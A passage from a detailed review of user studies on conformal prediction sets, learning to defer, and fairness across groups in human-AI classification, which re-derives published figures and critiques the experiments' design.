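2. Train a classifier with an extra output, "defer", in addition to the 100 labels. The training pushes up the probability of the true label and, on images that the expert gets right, also the probability of "defer". A weight on this second part controls how often the model defers.
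3. Defer an image whenever "defer" has the highest probability of all the outputs.
4. Remove from the calibration set every image that this rule would defer.
5. For the remaining calibration images, divide each label's probability by 1 minus the probability of "defer", so that the labels add up to 1 again. Then find the conformal threshold as usual.
6. Apply the deferral rule to each new image. If the rule defers, the person sees no set. Otherwise, the person sees a set built with the new threshold.

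The fourth step preserves the coverage guarantee. The same fixed rule filters the calibration images and the new images, so the ones that remain are still exchangeable. The guarantee becomes

P(true label is in the set | image is not deferred) ≥ 1 − α.

The earlier squirrel example shows why the sets can shrink. Its nine held-out photographs gave a cut-off of 0.30 for 80% coverage. Suppose the rule defers the two photographs where the true label got only 0.30 and 0.10. The calculation for the other seven puts the cut-off at 0.45. A new photograph with 0.60 for fox squirrel and 0.32 for marmot would previously have had both labels in its set, but now has only fox squirrel. (The example ignores the rescaling in step 5.)

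On CIFAR-100, deferring 20% of images reduced the average RAPS set from 3.75 labels to 2.36 at the same 90% coverage target. Some of that drop occurs because the average no longer includes the deferred images, many of which would have had long sets. Deferral also leaves fewer images for calibration, so a designer who defers 20% needs about 25% more calibration images to keep coverage equally stable.

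The guarantee covers only the images that come with a set. Accuracy on the others, which are deferred, depends on the person. Babbar's thesis extends the method to limit the person's error rate on deferred cases too. In tests with simulated experts, however, the method deferred nothing when the requested error rate was much lower than the expert's own. Later research has tried to avoid training a deferral rule. For example, *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to pass cases to several experts.

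### What smaller sets and deferral changed

For the second experiment, Babbar and colleagues recruited 60 people in two groups and chose 15 new images. One group saw ordinary RAPS sets for all 15. The other saw the smaller sets from the deferral method for 12 images and labeled the remaining three without a set. Both methods aimed for 90% coverage.

Accuracy was 0.67 with ordinary sets and 0.76 with the deferral method (p = 0.002), but average confidence hardly differed, at 7.28 and 7.31. Trust was 6.87 with ordinary sets and 8.00 with deferral. On the 12 images where both groups saw a set, participants rated the usefulness of the ordinary sets at 6.19 and of the smaller deferral sets at 7.93. Usefulness and trust had also risen in the first experiment, but accuracy had not.

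The choice of images strongly favoured the new method. Babbar and colleagues picked the 12 images at random from those where the deferral method gave a smaller set than ordinary RAPS and both sets contained the right answer. This excluded cases where a set was smaller because it had lost the right answer, which happens in normal use. The new method deferred the other three images, and their ordinary sets lacked the right answer, so withholding those sets could only remove wrong suggestions. In normal use, the method would also defer some images whose ordinary sets contained the right answer, and people would lose useful help.

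The nine-point gain is therefore closer to the most deferral could achieve with these participants than to its average effect. Even on these images, the gain varied with difficulty. In the thesis, accuracy on the hardest images was 0.55 with ordinary sets and 0.67 with deferral. On the easiest images, it was 0.87 with ordinary sets and 0.83 with deferral, a difference that chance could easily explain.

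### Three sets with only wrong labels

The three deferred images are the most informative part of the experiment, because the group with ordinary sets saw only wrong labels for them. Babbar and colleagues do not report that group's accuracy or ratings on these images separately. They do report averages for all 15 images and for the other 12, so simple subtraction gives the missing figures, provided that every image has equal weight in the averages. For accuracy, the calculation is

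(15 × 0.67 − 12 × 0.81) / 3 = 0.11.

The same calculation for the other measures and for the deferral group gives the last column of this table.

| Measure and group | All 15 images | 12 images, truth in both sets | 3 images, truth not in the ordinary set (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary sets | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy, deferral | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Confidence, ordinary sets | 7.28 | 7.31 | 7.16 |
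| Confidence, deferral | 7.31 | 7.78 | 5.43 |
| Usefulness, ordinary sets | 6.32 | 6.19 | 6.84 |

The deferral group has no calculated usefulness figure because its members rated usefulness only when they saw a set. Because the published averages are rounded, the accuracy figure of 0.11 could be anything from 0.065 to 0.155, and the confidence and usefulness figures could each be off by about 0.05.

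One figure from Babbar and colleagues can be used to check the subtraction. On the three images, 93.3% of the answers from the group with ordinary sets were wrong labels taken from the set, so at most 6.7% were right, which is at the very bottom of the range from the subtraction. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because 18.9% of answers on the other 12 images were wrong labels from the set, and combining the two rates gives an overall accuracy of at most 0.66, not the reported 0.67. By either calculation, people with misleading sets were right about one time in ten or less.

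People's average confidence rating was 7.3 when the set contained the correct answer and 7.2 when it did not, although their accuracy was 0.81 in the first case and about 0.1 in the second. They also rated the misleading sets as slightly more useful, by 0.65 points, but this doesn't establish that they preferred wrong sets. In the first experiment, people also rated sets as more useful on hard images than on easy ones, so the rating may mostly reflect how much help they felt they needed. The difference could also be due to chance, which can't be ruled out without the individual answers.

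The deferral group saw the same three images without a set. Its members were right 28% of the time, and their confidence fell to 5.4. People who saw the misleading sets were about 17 percentage points less accurate than the deferral group and about 1.7 points more confident. Seeing a list of plausible answers seems to have kept them from noticing that the images were difficult, as the deferral group apparently did. Part of the gap in confidence may exist because people in the deferral group took the missing set as a sign that the image was hard. With only three images, one unusual picture could also have a large effect on all of these figures.

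Although the two groups' averages were nearly equal (7.28 and 7.31), their confidence varied differently across images. In the deferral group, confidence was more than two points higher on the 12 images that people mostly got right than on the three they mostly got wrong. In the group with ordinary sets, the difference was about 0.15. This suggests that confidence was a much better guide to accuracy in the deferral group, though a full test of discrimination would need the individual answers.

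The error rates also show that people rarely chose a label outside the ordinary sets. On the 12 images whose sets contained the right answer, 81% of answers were right and nearly all the rest (18.9%) were wrong labels from the set. Including the three misleading images, the adoption rate was about 99%, though only 80% of the sets contained the right answer. With the smaller sets, 6.3% of answers were wrong labels from the set. If that figure also refers to the 12 images, it accounts for about half of the group's mistakes on them, and the rest came from people who chose a label outside a set that contained the right answer.

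Another way to protect people from misleading sets is to ask for their own ideas first. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a person proposes a set of possible answers and the model then revises it. If the person's set contains the true answer, the model may remove it only with a small probability that the designer chooses. A second limit restricts how often the model fails to add the true answer when the person's set lacks it. With this method, some of the people who could have labelled the three images correctly without help might have kept the correct label in the set, although they could still have chosen a wrong one.

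### Hand-picked images and small groups

Cresswell and colleagues criticize both experiments because the researchers selected the images by hand. Images chosen for how the model performed on them are not exchangeable with the calibration images, so the 90% guarantee no longer applies. In the first experiment, the sets probably contained the true label for all 18 images. In the second, the ordinary sets contained it for 12 of 15 images, or 80%. The smaller sets, made for 12 of the images, all contained it.

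The choice of images can also shift coverage when researchers are not trying to favour one display. Jessica Hullman, a co-author of the larger image-labelling trial by Zhang and colleagues, reports in a March 2024 post that the trial's prediction sets contained the correct label for just over 80% of all the distorted images, but for 95% of those that participants saw.

Average trust was 8.00 in both groups whose sets always or probably always contained the correct answer, and 6.87 in the group whose sets missed it on three of 15 images. This is consistent with people having some sense of how reliable the sets were. But the ordinary sets in the second experiment were also designed to be longer than the sets they were compared with, and people may dislike long lists. Each person gave only one trust rating, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

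The p-values account for sampling variation among participants but not among the 18 or 15 images. Adding more people would make the averages for these images more precise, but it would not show whether the results hold for other images. This matters most for the deferred images, because 30 people answered each one but there were only three of them. The larger trials that followed used many more images and participants.

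Some of the reported numbers also conflict. The abstract gives 120 participants, but the main text describes 30 in the first experiment and 60 in the second, and the appendix gives different numbers again. The authors' poster lists 15 images in the first experiment instead of 18. For the main accuracy result in the second experiment, the p-value of 0.002 and the effect size fit two groups of 30, but the printed margins of error, ±0.08 and ±0.05, are too wide to be consistent with them. If those margins were right, the nine-point gain would be at the edge of statistical significance. The effect size implies an interval of about 3 to 15 points for the gain.

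The participants, whom Babbar and colleagues call experts, were online workers with no special training in the task. In a separate test, 20 participants labelled randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images without help and were right 69% of the time, so the simulated expert's accuracy was set at 70%. Deferral is meant to give people the cases they handle better than the model. Here the method learned from the simulated expert, and the real participants were right only about 28% of the time on the three images it left to them.

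## Randomised trials that held coverage equal, and what they found across groups

Babbar and colleagues used a few hand-picked images, so their experiments could not show whether prediction sets help people with ordinary cases. Cresswell and colleagues tested this on randomly drawn cases with 450 paid online participants, and preregistered their analysis plan. On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists of three labels that contained the right answer about as often. A follow-up trial, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), found that the gains differed between groups, such as younger and older people in photographs. A method that gives every group the same coverage made the gains more unequal.

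### How the researchers matched coverage

The tasks in the first trial needed only fluent English. For ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects taken from awkward angles, participants saw each photograph for 0.22 seconds and chose one of 20 labels. For GoEmotions, they chose which of ten labels best described the emotion in a Reddit comment. For Few-NERD, they read a sentence from Wikipedia and chose one of 20 labels for what a highlighted name referred to, such as an athlete, a company or a body of water.

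Each task had three groups of 50 people. One group had no help, one saw the model's top three labels and one saw a conformal set. After 20 practice trials, each person completed 100 test trials for ObjectNet or 50 for the other tasks. The correct answer appeared after every response. People could pick any label, whereas some other experiments require them to choose from the set.

A designer can choose the coverage of a conformal set in advance, but the coverage of a top-3 list depends on the model. Cresswell and colleagues therefore started from the top-3 lists:

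1. Make a top-3 list for every case in the calibration set, and count how often the right label is missing. For GoEmotions, it was missing 8.5% of the time.
2. Use this rate as α when sizing the conformal sets on the same calibration cases.
3. Draw new cases at random for the trial, and show both groups the same coverage figure, which was 92% for GoEmotions.

The table gives the results on the test data, from which the researchers drew the trial cases.

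| | ObjectNet | GoEmotions | Few-NERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top label is right | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Coverage of top-3 lists | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Coverage of conformal sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average labels in a conformal set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |

Coverage was nearly equal for ObjectNet and Few-NERD. For GoEmotions, the top-3 lists contained the right label 2.6 percentage points more often, which gave them a small advantage.

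Conformal sets were still shorter on average than top-3 lists, and their length varied with the model's uncertainty. The trial cannot separate the effects of these two differences, because both are present in every comparison. Neither display ranked its labels, so participants could identify the model's top-ranked label only when a conformal set contained a single label. A ranked top-3 list would have shown it every time, which might have narrowed the gap.

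### Accuracy and response time

The next table gives differences in accuracy as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among people within the groups. P-values are in brackets.

| Comparison | ObjectNet | GoEmotions | Few-NERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 lists over no help | 0.3 (0.1) | 0.8 (<0.001) | 0.6 (0.003) |
| Conformal sets over no help | 0.8 (<0.001) | 1.0 (<0.001) | 1.0 (<0.001) |
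| Conformal sets over top-3 lists | 0.5 (0.01) | 0.4 (0.02) | 0.7 (<0.001) |

On GoEmotions, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-3 lists, so an effect of 0.4 corresponds to about two more correct answers in 50. Based on the standard errors, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 0 to 7 percentage points. The evidence from GoEmotions alone is modest, but the three tasks had separate participants and all gave the same result. Combining their p-values with Fisher's method gives about 0.00002.

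The team departed from its registered plan in two ways. It replaced a collection of Twitter posts with Few-NERD after finding that many posts were not in English, and Few-NERD produced the largest advantage for conformal sets over top-3 lists. It also replaced the planned analysis of variance, which compares all groups at once, with one-sided t-tests between pairs of groups. Neither change is likely to explain the main result, because the other two tasks also favoured conformal sets and all three p-values would stay below 0.05 if doubled for two-sided tests.

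Results for response time were less consistent. The conformal group was fastest on ObjectNet and Few-NERD, but the unaided group was fastest on GoEmotions. The differences were statistically significant only on Few-NERD, with d = 0.9 for conformal sets against both no help and top-3 lists. A short list can save time by narrowing the options, but reading it also takes time.

### The effect of longer sets and a weaker model

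Cresswell and colleagues then recruited 150 more people to test the effect of varying the sets. For GoEmotions, they kept the same model and target coverage but used a less well-tuned version of RAPS, which raised the average set size from 2.49 labels to 2.77. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9% but stayed above the 55.4% for top-3 lists.

For sets of any given length, people were about equally accurate under both versions, but the longer version produced fewer sets with one label, where people did best. This is weak evidence that shorter sets help people more at the same coverage. The difference of 2.2 points has a standard error of about 1.8, so chance could easily explain it, and the registered plan did not include the comparison.

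People were less accurate with longer sets partly because those cases were harder, as people without any help also did worse on them. Comparing one-label sets with four-label sets therefore mixes the effect of the set with the difficulty of the case. Comparing groups on the same kind of case is more useful, and in that comparison the advantage of conformal sets was largest when they had one label.

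For ObjectNet, the researchers also used a weaker model, whose top label was right 61.1% of the time instead of 83.3%. The better model helped people in the conformal group much more than people in the top-3 group, although coverage rose by about the same amount for both. With the better model, many more conformal sets had only one label, while people in the top-3 group still had to choose among three.

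On GoEmotions and Few-NERD, the model's top label was right more often than the people it was helping (67.2% against 59.1% on GoEmotions), so using the model alone would have been more accurate on these two tasks. On ObjectNet, all three groups of people were more accurate than the model, including the group without help.

Differences in the models' training may explain this pattern. The GoEmotions and Few-NERD models were trained on other examples from the same datasets, so they could learn the labellers' habits. The ObjectNet model was not trained on examples from ObjectNet. This difference matters most for GoEmotions, because whether a comment expresses approval or optimism is often debatable, and some of the participants' "errors" may be reasonable readings that differ from the recorded label.

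### What a matching adoption rate can show

People in the conformal group chose an answer from the set about as often as the stated coverage would suggest.

| Task | Stated coverage | Adoption, conformal sets | Adoption, top-3 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| GoEmotions | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| Few-NERD | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying length may better show people when to trust them, since adoption of top-3 lists was higher than the stated coverage. But the stated coverage was measured on the calibration data. On the test data, the top-3 lists for GoEmotions contained the right label 94.4% of the time, so the 94% adoption rate was not too high. For Few-NERD, adoption was slightly above actual coverage with both top-3 lists and conformal sets. ObjectNet is the only dataset where adoption still exceeded coverage by more with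 top-3 lists (about two percentage points) than with conformal sets (about one).

Results can differ widely even when the match is perfect. Suppose four people each answer 100 questions using sets with 92% coverage, so eight of each person's sets lack the right answer.

| When the person rejects the set | Adoption rate | Most right answers possible |
|---|---|---|
| On the eight questions where it lacks the right answer | 92% | 100 |
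| On eight questions where it contains the right answer | 92% | 84 |
| On eight questions chosen at random | 92% | about 85 on average |
| Never | 100% | 92 |

The person who rejects eight good sets loses those eight questions and the eight where the set lacks the right answer, which leaves 84. Yet this person has the same adoption rate as someone who could get everything right.

The last two rows show that an adoption rate equal to coverage can be a mistake. People who cannot tell which sets lack the right answer do best if they always choose from the set, so an adoption rate above coverage may be better for them. If they instead reject 8% of sets because they know that 8% are wrong, they lose about seven right answers in a hundred.

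With the weaker ObjectNet model, coverage was only about 80%, and adoption was again close to coverage. People may have adjusted their reliance to the quality of the sets, especially since they saw the right answer after every trial. But people who ignored the sets would also choose from them less often when the sets were worse, because fewer of their own answers would be in them.

The published figures for GoEmotions imply that at least six in ten of the conformal group's mistakes were wrong choices from sets that contained the right label. About 92% of the group's answers came from the set and 59.1% of all answers were right, so at least 33% of answers were wrong labels from the set. Only about 8% of sets lacked the right label. Even if people chose from every one of those sets, at least about 25% of all answers were wrong choices from sets that contained the right label, out of the 41%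 that were wrong. For these participants, choosing within the set was a bigger problem than deciding whether to trust it, and the adoption rate does not measure how well they chose within it.

### Unequal gains across groups

In the first trial, the ObjectNet model was poor at recognizing bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, and people who saw its conformal sets tended to do worse on these objects than people without the model's help. If the categories had been groups of patients, some groups would have been better off if their doctors had not used the model.

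The follow-up trial therefore measured gains separately for each group. The groups were the people in the material, and had nothing to do with who the participants were. There were again three tasks:

- FACET, photographs of people whose occupation participants had to choose from 20 options. The groups were younger (apparently under 25), middle, older (apparently over 65) and unknown age. Each photograph appeared for one second.
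- BiosBias, short biographies with ten possible occupations. The groups were women and men, inferred from pronouns.
- RAVDESS, recordings of actors who spoke short phrases with one of eight emotions. The groups were female and male speakers.

Cresswell and colleagues recruited 600 new participants and randomly assigned 50 to each combination of task and display. Each person answered 50 questions and earned a bonus of one penny for every right answer. They used only ten fixed selections of 50 questions per task, so that people with different displays often saw the same cases. This reduced the chance that one group would do better just because its questions were easier.

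One display offered no help. The other three were prediction sets with a target coverage of 90%:

- Ordinary conformal sets used a single threshold for all groups.
- Equal-coverage sets used a separate threshold for each group, calculated only from that group's calibration cases. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction. It guarantees the target coverage within each group, and other researchers had proposed equal coverage as the standard of fairness for prediction sets.
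- Average-k sets kept every label above a fixed probability. The researchers adjusted this cut-off until the sets reached 90% coverage on held-out data. These sets have no formal guarantee.

The main results are odds ratios. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 60% accuracy means odds of 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.37 would raise these odds to about 2.06, or 67% accuracy, and an odds ratio of 0.91 would lower accuracy to about 58%. The statistical model behind the table accounts for case difficulty and for each person giving 50 answers. Asterisks mark odds ratios that differ from 1 at the 5% level.

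| Task and group | Ordinary conformal sets | Equal-coverage sets | Average-k sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACET, younger | 1.34 | 1.37* | 1.19 |
| FACET, middle | 1.20* | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| FACET, older | 1.08 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| FACET, unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| BiosBias, female | 1.46* | 1.91* | 1.91* |
| BiosBias, male | 1.63* | 1.44* | 1.42* |
| RAVDESS, female | 1.34* | 1.43* | 1.32* |
| RAVDESS, male | 1.36* | 1.12 | 1.30* |

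The researchers measured inequality by dividing the largest odds ratio in each task by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means that all groups gained equally. With ordinary conformal sets, the ratio was 1.26 for FACET, 1.12 for BiosBias and 1.01 for RAVDESS. With equal-coverage sets, it rose to 1.51, 1.33 and 1.28.

The simple accuracy figures for FACET show the same pattern. The gap in accuracy gains between the groups that benefited most and least was 1.8 percentage points for average-k sets, 3.2 for ordinary conformal sets and 6.3 for equal-coverage sets. Without help, people were less accurate on the groups that were hard for the model, so unequal gains tended to widen an existing gap.

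The evidence for harm to any one group is much weaker. Only 91 of the 1,400 FACET test images showed older people, which implies about 160 answers for this group with each display. If those answers were independent, the odds ratio of 0.91 would have a 95% interval at least as wide as 0.6 to 1.4. Equal-coverage sets may therefore have helped or harmed accuracy on images of older people.

The inequality measure also has no significance test or margin of error. Because it divides the largest figure by the smallest, chance will push it above 1, and more so with FACET's four groups. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the difference between the two conformal methods, because the measure was higher for equal-coverage sets in all three tasks, as the researchers had predicted before the trial. But if each method were equally likely to score higher on any task, this result would still occur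 one time in eight.

Equal gains are also only one possible aim. On BiosBias, equal-coverage sets raised the odds ratio for women's biographies from 1.46 to 1.91 and lowered it for men's from 1.63 to 1.44. The gap between the gains widened and now favoured women's biographies, but the average gain was probably higher. The case against equal coverage is clearer on RAVDESS, where it slightly increased the gain for female speakers and removed most of the gain for male speakers.

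### Why equal coverage can make gains less equal

Cresswell and colleagues attribute the result to set size. When a model is less accurate on one group, a single threshold usually gives that group lower coverage. To bring both groups to the same target, the designer has to add labels to the harder group's sets and remove labels from the easier group's. People do better with shorter sets, so the change mostly helps them with the group that was already easier.

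Suppose, as an invented example, that an ordinary set includes every occupation with a probability of at least 0.30, and that coverage is higher for younger people than for older people. Equalizing coverage might raise the cut-off to 0.40 for younger people and lower it to 0.10 for older people. If a younger person's photograph had 0.60 for guitarist and 0.35 for singer, its set would shrink from two labels to one. If an older person's photograph had 0.45 for farmer, 0.25 for laborer and 0.15 for craftsman, its set would grow from one label to three. The larger set would gain the right answer if the older person is a craftsman, but only two wrong answers if the person is a farmer.

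The table shows how the actual sets changed. It lists the largest gap between groups in coverage (percentage points) and in average set size (labels), along with the inequality in gains.

| Task and sets | Coverage gap | Size gap | Inequality in gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACET, average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| FACET, ordinary | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| FACET, equal-coverage | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
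| BiosBias, average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| BiosBias, ordinary | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| BiosBias, equal-coverage | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| RAVDESS, average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| RAVDESS, ordinary | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| RAVDESS, equal-coverage | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

In every task, equal-coverage sets had the smallest gap in coverage between groups and the largest gap in set size. Their gains were also the most unequal for FACET and RAVDESS. Differences between groups in how often people chose from the sets do not seem to explain the pattern. Cresswell and colleagues found no strong link between those differences and inequality, and the most equal result came with the largest difference.

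BiosBias is an exception. Its average-k sets were almost exactly the same size for women and men, yet the gains were as unequal as with equal-coverage sets. Something other than average size must explain this, perhaps which wrong labels the sets contained, or chance. FACET's average-k sets also had a larger size gap than its ordinary sets but more equal gains. This may be less of a problem for the theory, because the two groups that differed most in set size need not be the ones that gained most and least.

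The trial randomly assigned people to displays, so it is good evidence about the displays as a whole. It is weaker evidence that set size caused the inequality, because equalizing coverage also changed set size and the share of one-label sets. An experiment could test set size more directly by adding wrong labels to one group's sets, which would lengthen them without changing their coverage.

### Equal set size as a goal

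Cresswell and colleagues recommend that designers aim for equal set sizes, or equal shares of one-label sets, instead of equal coverage. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, tested this advice on more methods, using language models in place of human participants. The models received the same kinds of cases and sets and had to choose an answer. For all three tasks from the human trial, equal-coverage sets again led to more unequal gains than ordinary conformal sets.

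The effect sizes for human participants and a language model did not match well. On RAVDESS, the group that benefited more from equal-coverage sets gained 28% more than the other group when the participants were human and 79% more when a language model took their place. On BiosBias, the figures were 33% and 8%. Language models may be useful for choosing which methods to test on people, as Liu and colleagues propose, but the language-model results do not count as a replication with people.

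Across four tasks, including a new one about income, Liu and colleagues found that gains tended to be more equal across groups when a method's set sizes differed less between groups, and less equal when its coverage differed less. They favour a method that sets separate thresholds for clusters of labels with similar difficulty and ignores which group a person belongs to. A method that first limits set size had the most equal gains on FACET and BiosBias, but its sets were larger and less helpful, averaging 3.50 labels on FACET compared with 2.62 for ordinary conformal sets. Equal set size is therefore not enough, since a designer could always achieve it by adding labels to the smaller sets.

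Overall averages can also hide how groups differ within each occupation. Suppose sets for women's biographies average 1.2 labels in an easy occupation and 3.2 in a hard one, while men's average 1.0 and 3.0. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men are in the easy occupation, the overall averages are 1.6 for women and 2.6 for men. A designer who looked only at the overall averages would try to shorten the men's sets, even though the women's are longer in both occupations.

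Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, found reversals of this kind in real data, including a larger collection of the same biographies. Most of the reversals in the biographies disappeared after the researchers reweighted the data to make women's and men's cases more comparable. Equal overall coverage can also hide differences within occupations. Even after the researchers calibrated sets separately for women and men, coverage within one occupation still differed between them by up to 16 percentage points. An adjustment to the scores reduced the largest gap to 9 points and barely changed the average set size. The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether the adjustment would make people's gains more equal.

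### No ratings of confidence

Neither human trial collected participants' ratings of their own confidence, the usefulness of the sets or their trust in the model. In the 2022 experiments, participants gave higher ratings with prediction sets than with a single label, but they were no more accurate. The first Cresswell trial found higher accuracy, but it cannot show whether ratings also rose.

The GoEmotions group with conformal sets was right on 59% of its answers. Its members might have known that they were right about that often, or they might have taken the 92% on the screen as the chance that their own answer was right, and so been overconfident by 33 points. The published accuracy, adoption rates and response times fit both possibilities equally well.

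Confidence ratings would have been especially useful in the follow-up trial. If equal-coverage sets did make people less accurate on photographs of older people, a supervisor could still catch some of the extra mistakes, provided people were also less confident in those answers. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate their confidence after each answer, before the correct one appears. They would also need a group that never sees the correct answers, because regular feedback may teach people how often they are wrong, and many real decisions come without feedback.

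## What people would pay for a prediction set, and what it earned them

Unlike Cresswell and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues measured how much people valued the displays as well as how much the displays helped them, both in dollars. Their 600 participants earned $0.25 for each photograph they labelled correctly, and afterwards said how much they would pay to have the same display again. The average offers were $1.70 for a top-1 display, $1.84 for a top-10 display and $1.78 for a prediction set. The displays had raised average earnings by about $0.86, $0.88 and $0.98 respectively. On average, people overvalued all three, and they valued the top-10 display most although the prediction set helped most. The overvaluation is too large to be due to chance, but the difference in ranking could easily be.

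### How the trial varied the photographs

The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 possible labels. One group of 150 people had no help, and three other groups of the same size each saw one of the displays. The prediction sets were RAPS sets built for 95% coverage. People who disagreed with the display could type in another label or search a tree of categories. The screen also showed participants their earnings so far.

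Each person labelled 16 photographs, of which four were undistorted and 12 had added blur, snow or frost. Half of each kind were "easy" and half were "hard", and within each half the model's sets were either smaller or larger than a cut-off. This made eight types of photograph, with ten examples of each.

The researchers defined difficulty by the model's loss, −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the true label. Photographs with a loss of up to 0.72 counted as easy, which means p was at least about 0.49. A label with that much probability is nearly always the model's first choice, so "easy" in effect means the model was right. The top label was correct for all 40 easy photographs but only ten of the 40 hard ones. Sorting photographs this way requires knowing the true labels, so designers cannot use the results as a rule for when to show which display.

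The sets participants saw were also much longer than this classifier's usual sets. For undistorted photographs they averaged 20 labels, although more than half of the sets in the pool the researchers drew those photographs from had a single label.

### Where sets helped and where they did not

The table gives the percentage of right answers and, in brackets, the percentage of photographs for which the display contained the right label. The 38% for unaided people on easy distorted photographs is calculated from that group's other figures, assuming that each type of photograph counts equally.

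| Photographs | Average set size | No help | Top-1 | Top-10 | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, hard, smaller sets | 8 | – | 55.6 (40) | 64.5 (100) | 74.2 (90) |
| Distorted, easy | 17 | 38 | 89.6 (100) | 85.7 (100) | 79.5 (100) |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 23.6 | 16.9 (0) | 36.3 (60) | 45.1 (90) |
| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 52.2 | 40.9 (10) | 30.1 (20) | 51.1 (90) |
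| All undistorted | 20 | 53 | 74 (73) | 76 (98) | 73 (95) |
| All distorted | 39 | 38 | 59 (52) | 59 (70) | 63 (95) |

Of the three displays, prediction sets led to the lowest accuracy on the easy distorted photographs, although people using them were still twice as accurate as people without help. All three displays included the right label every time, so the differences come entirely from how often people chose a different one. They did so in 10% of answers with the top-1 display, 14% with the top-10 display and 20% with sets.

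The prediction sets for these photographs averaged about 17 labels, so they were longer on average than the top-10 lists, and their length may be enough to explain this result. Zhang and colleagues found it puzzling because they compared the ten labels in the top-10 display with an average set size of five, which applies only to the half of the photographs with smaller sets. The top-10 display also gave a probability for each label, which may have helped people choose.

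Prediction sets helped most, relative to the other displays, on hard distorted photographs where the sets were smaller. The sets contained the right label for nine of the ten photographs, compared with six for the top-10 display and none for the top-1 display. People who saw the top-1 display did worse than people with no help.

This advantage differs from the one in Cresswell and colleagues' first trial, where sets and fixed lists had about the same coverage. Here the sets grew when the model became uncertain, so they still included the right label when the fixed lists did not. This trial does not show what happens when distortion makes the sets fail too. Jessica Hullman writes that the researchers would have had to cherry-pick photographs to make the sets fail as badly as the top label did.

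On hard distorted photographs with larger sets (about 91 labels), people with sets did no better than people without help (51.1% and 52.2%). People shown the top-10 display did much worse than people without help, probably because it contained the right label for only two of the ten photographs and they chose from it anyway. As Zhang and colleagues suggest, withholding all predictions might have been best for these photographs.

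Unaided people did better on those photographs (52%) than on the easy distorted ones (38%), so the photographs that were hard for the model were not always hard for people. With only ten photographs of each type, a few unusual ones could have a large effect. The statistical model behind these figures allows for differences between participants but not between individual photographs, so its margins of error are probably too narrow.

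The trial also measured how many steps in the category tree separated each answer from the correct label. On hard distorted photographs with smaller sets, the average was 4.2 steps with prediction sets, 4.8 with the top-10 display, 5.7 with no help and 6.2 with the top-1 display. Correct answers count as zero steps, so these averages mostly reflect accuracy. But when sets were larger, answers were slightly closer to the truth (about 3.4 steps) without a clear gain in accuracy. With a long list, people may sometimes choose a near miss, such as the wrong breed of dog instead of the wrong animal.

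Prediction sets led by four percentage points across all distorted photographs. The published abstract describes sets as having "some advantage" on such images, which fits the data better than "excel", the word used in the abstract on the research group's website.

### Right labels that people missed

People often chose a wrong label even when the right one was displayed. For undistorted photographs, Zhang and colleagues report that the right label was displayed for 60% of the wrong answers in the group with prediction sets and 80% of those in the top-10 group.

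Both figures look too low. The sets contained the right label for 95% of undistorted photographs, and people answered 73% correctly. Even if people got the other 5% all wrong, the set contained the right label for at least 22 of every 27 wrong answers, or 81%. The same calculation gives about 90% for the top-10 group. Both results assume that participants saw each photograph about equally often.

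On hard distorted photographs, the sets contained the right label 90% of the time, but people chose it only 45% of the time with smaller sets and 51% with larger ones. So in at least 39% of cases, people missed a right label that was in the set. They did much worse than the expert that Ding and colleagues simulated, who would have scored 90%, and much better than the simulated guesser, who would have been right only a few times in a hundred with such long lists.

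Set size seems to matter for undistorted photographs too. On the hard ones, people with sets were right 74.2% of the time when the sets were smaller and 52.8% when they were larger. The smaller sets averaged 8 labels and the larger ones about 52, according to the paper's table, and the averages in Hullman's post agree. The paper's text mistakenly gives 2.6 and 19.5, which are the averages for the easy photographs. This mistake makes people look much more sensitive to set size than they were. The smaller and larger sets also came from different photographs, so harder pictures may explain part of the drop.

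### Whether people really overvalued the displays

After the last photograph, participants imagined being invited to label another 16 similar ones for the same rewards, and stated how much they would pay, from $0 to $8, to have the same kind of display. If someone cares only about money, a display that raises their bonus by $1 is worth $1 to them. Their offer can therefore be too high or too low, unlike a usefulness rating from 1 to 10.

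Each group's average bonus is its accuracy times the $4 maximum. The gain from each display is the average bonus of the group that used it minus that of the unaided group.

| Display | Accuracy | Average bonus | Gain, as printed | Gain, by subtraction | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | $1.64 | – | – | – | – |
| Top-1 | 63% | $2.52 | $0.86 | $0.88 | $1.70 | $1.00 |
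| Top-10 | 64% | $2.56 | $0.88 | $0.92 | $1.84 | $1.50 |
| Prediction set | 66% | $2.64 | $0.98 | $1.00 | $1.78 | $1.00 |

The printed gains differ from the printed bonuses by two to four cents. Rounding could just about account for this, and the differences do not affect the conclusions.

On average, people offered $0.84 too much for the top-1 display, $0.96 too much for the top-10 display and $0.80 too much for the prediction set. All three 95% intervals are well above zero, and the interval for prediction sets is $0.54 to $1.10.

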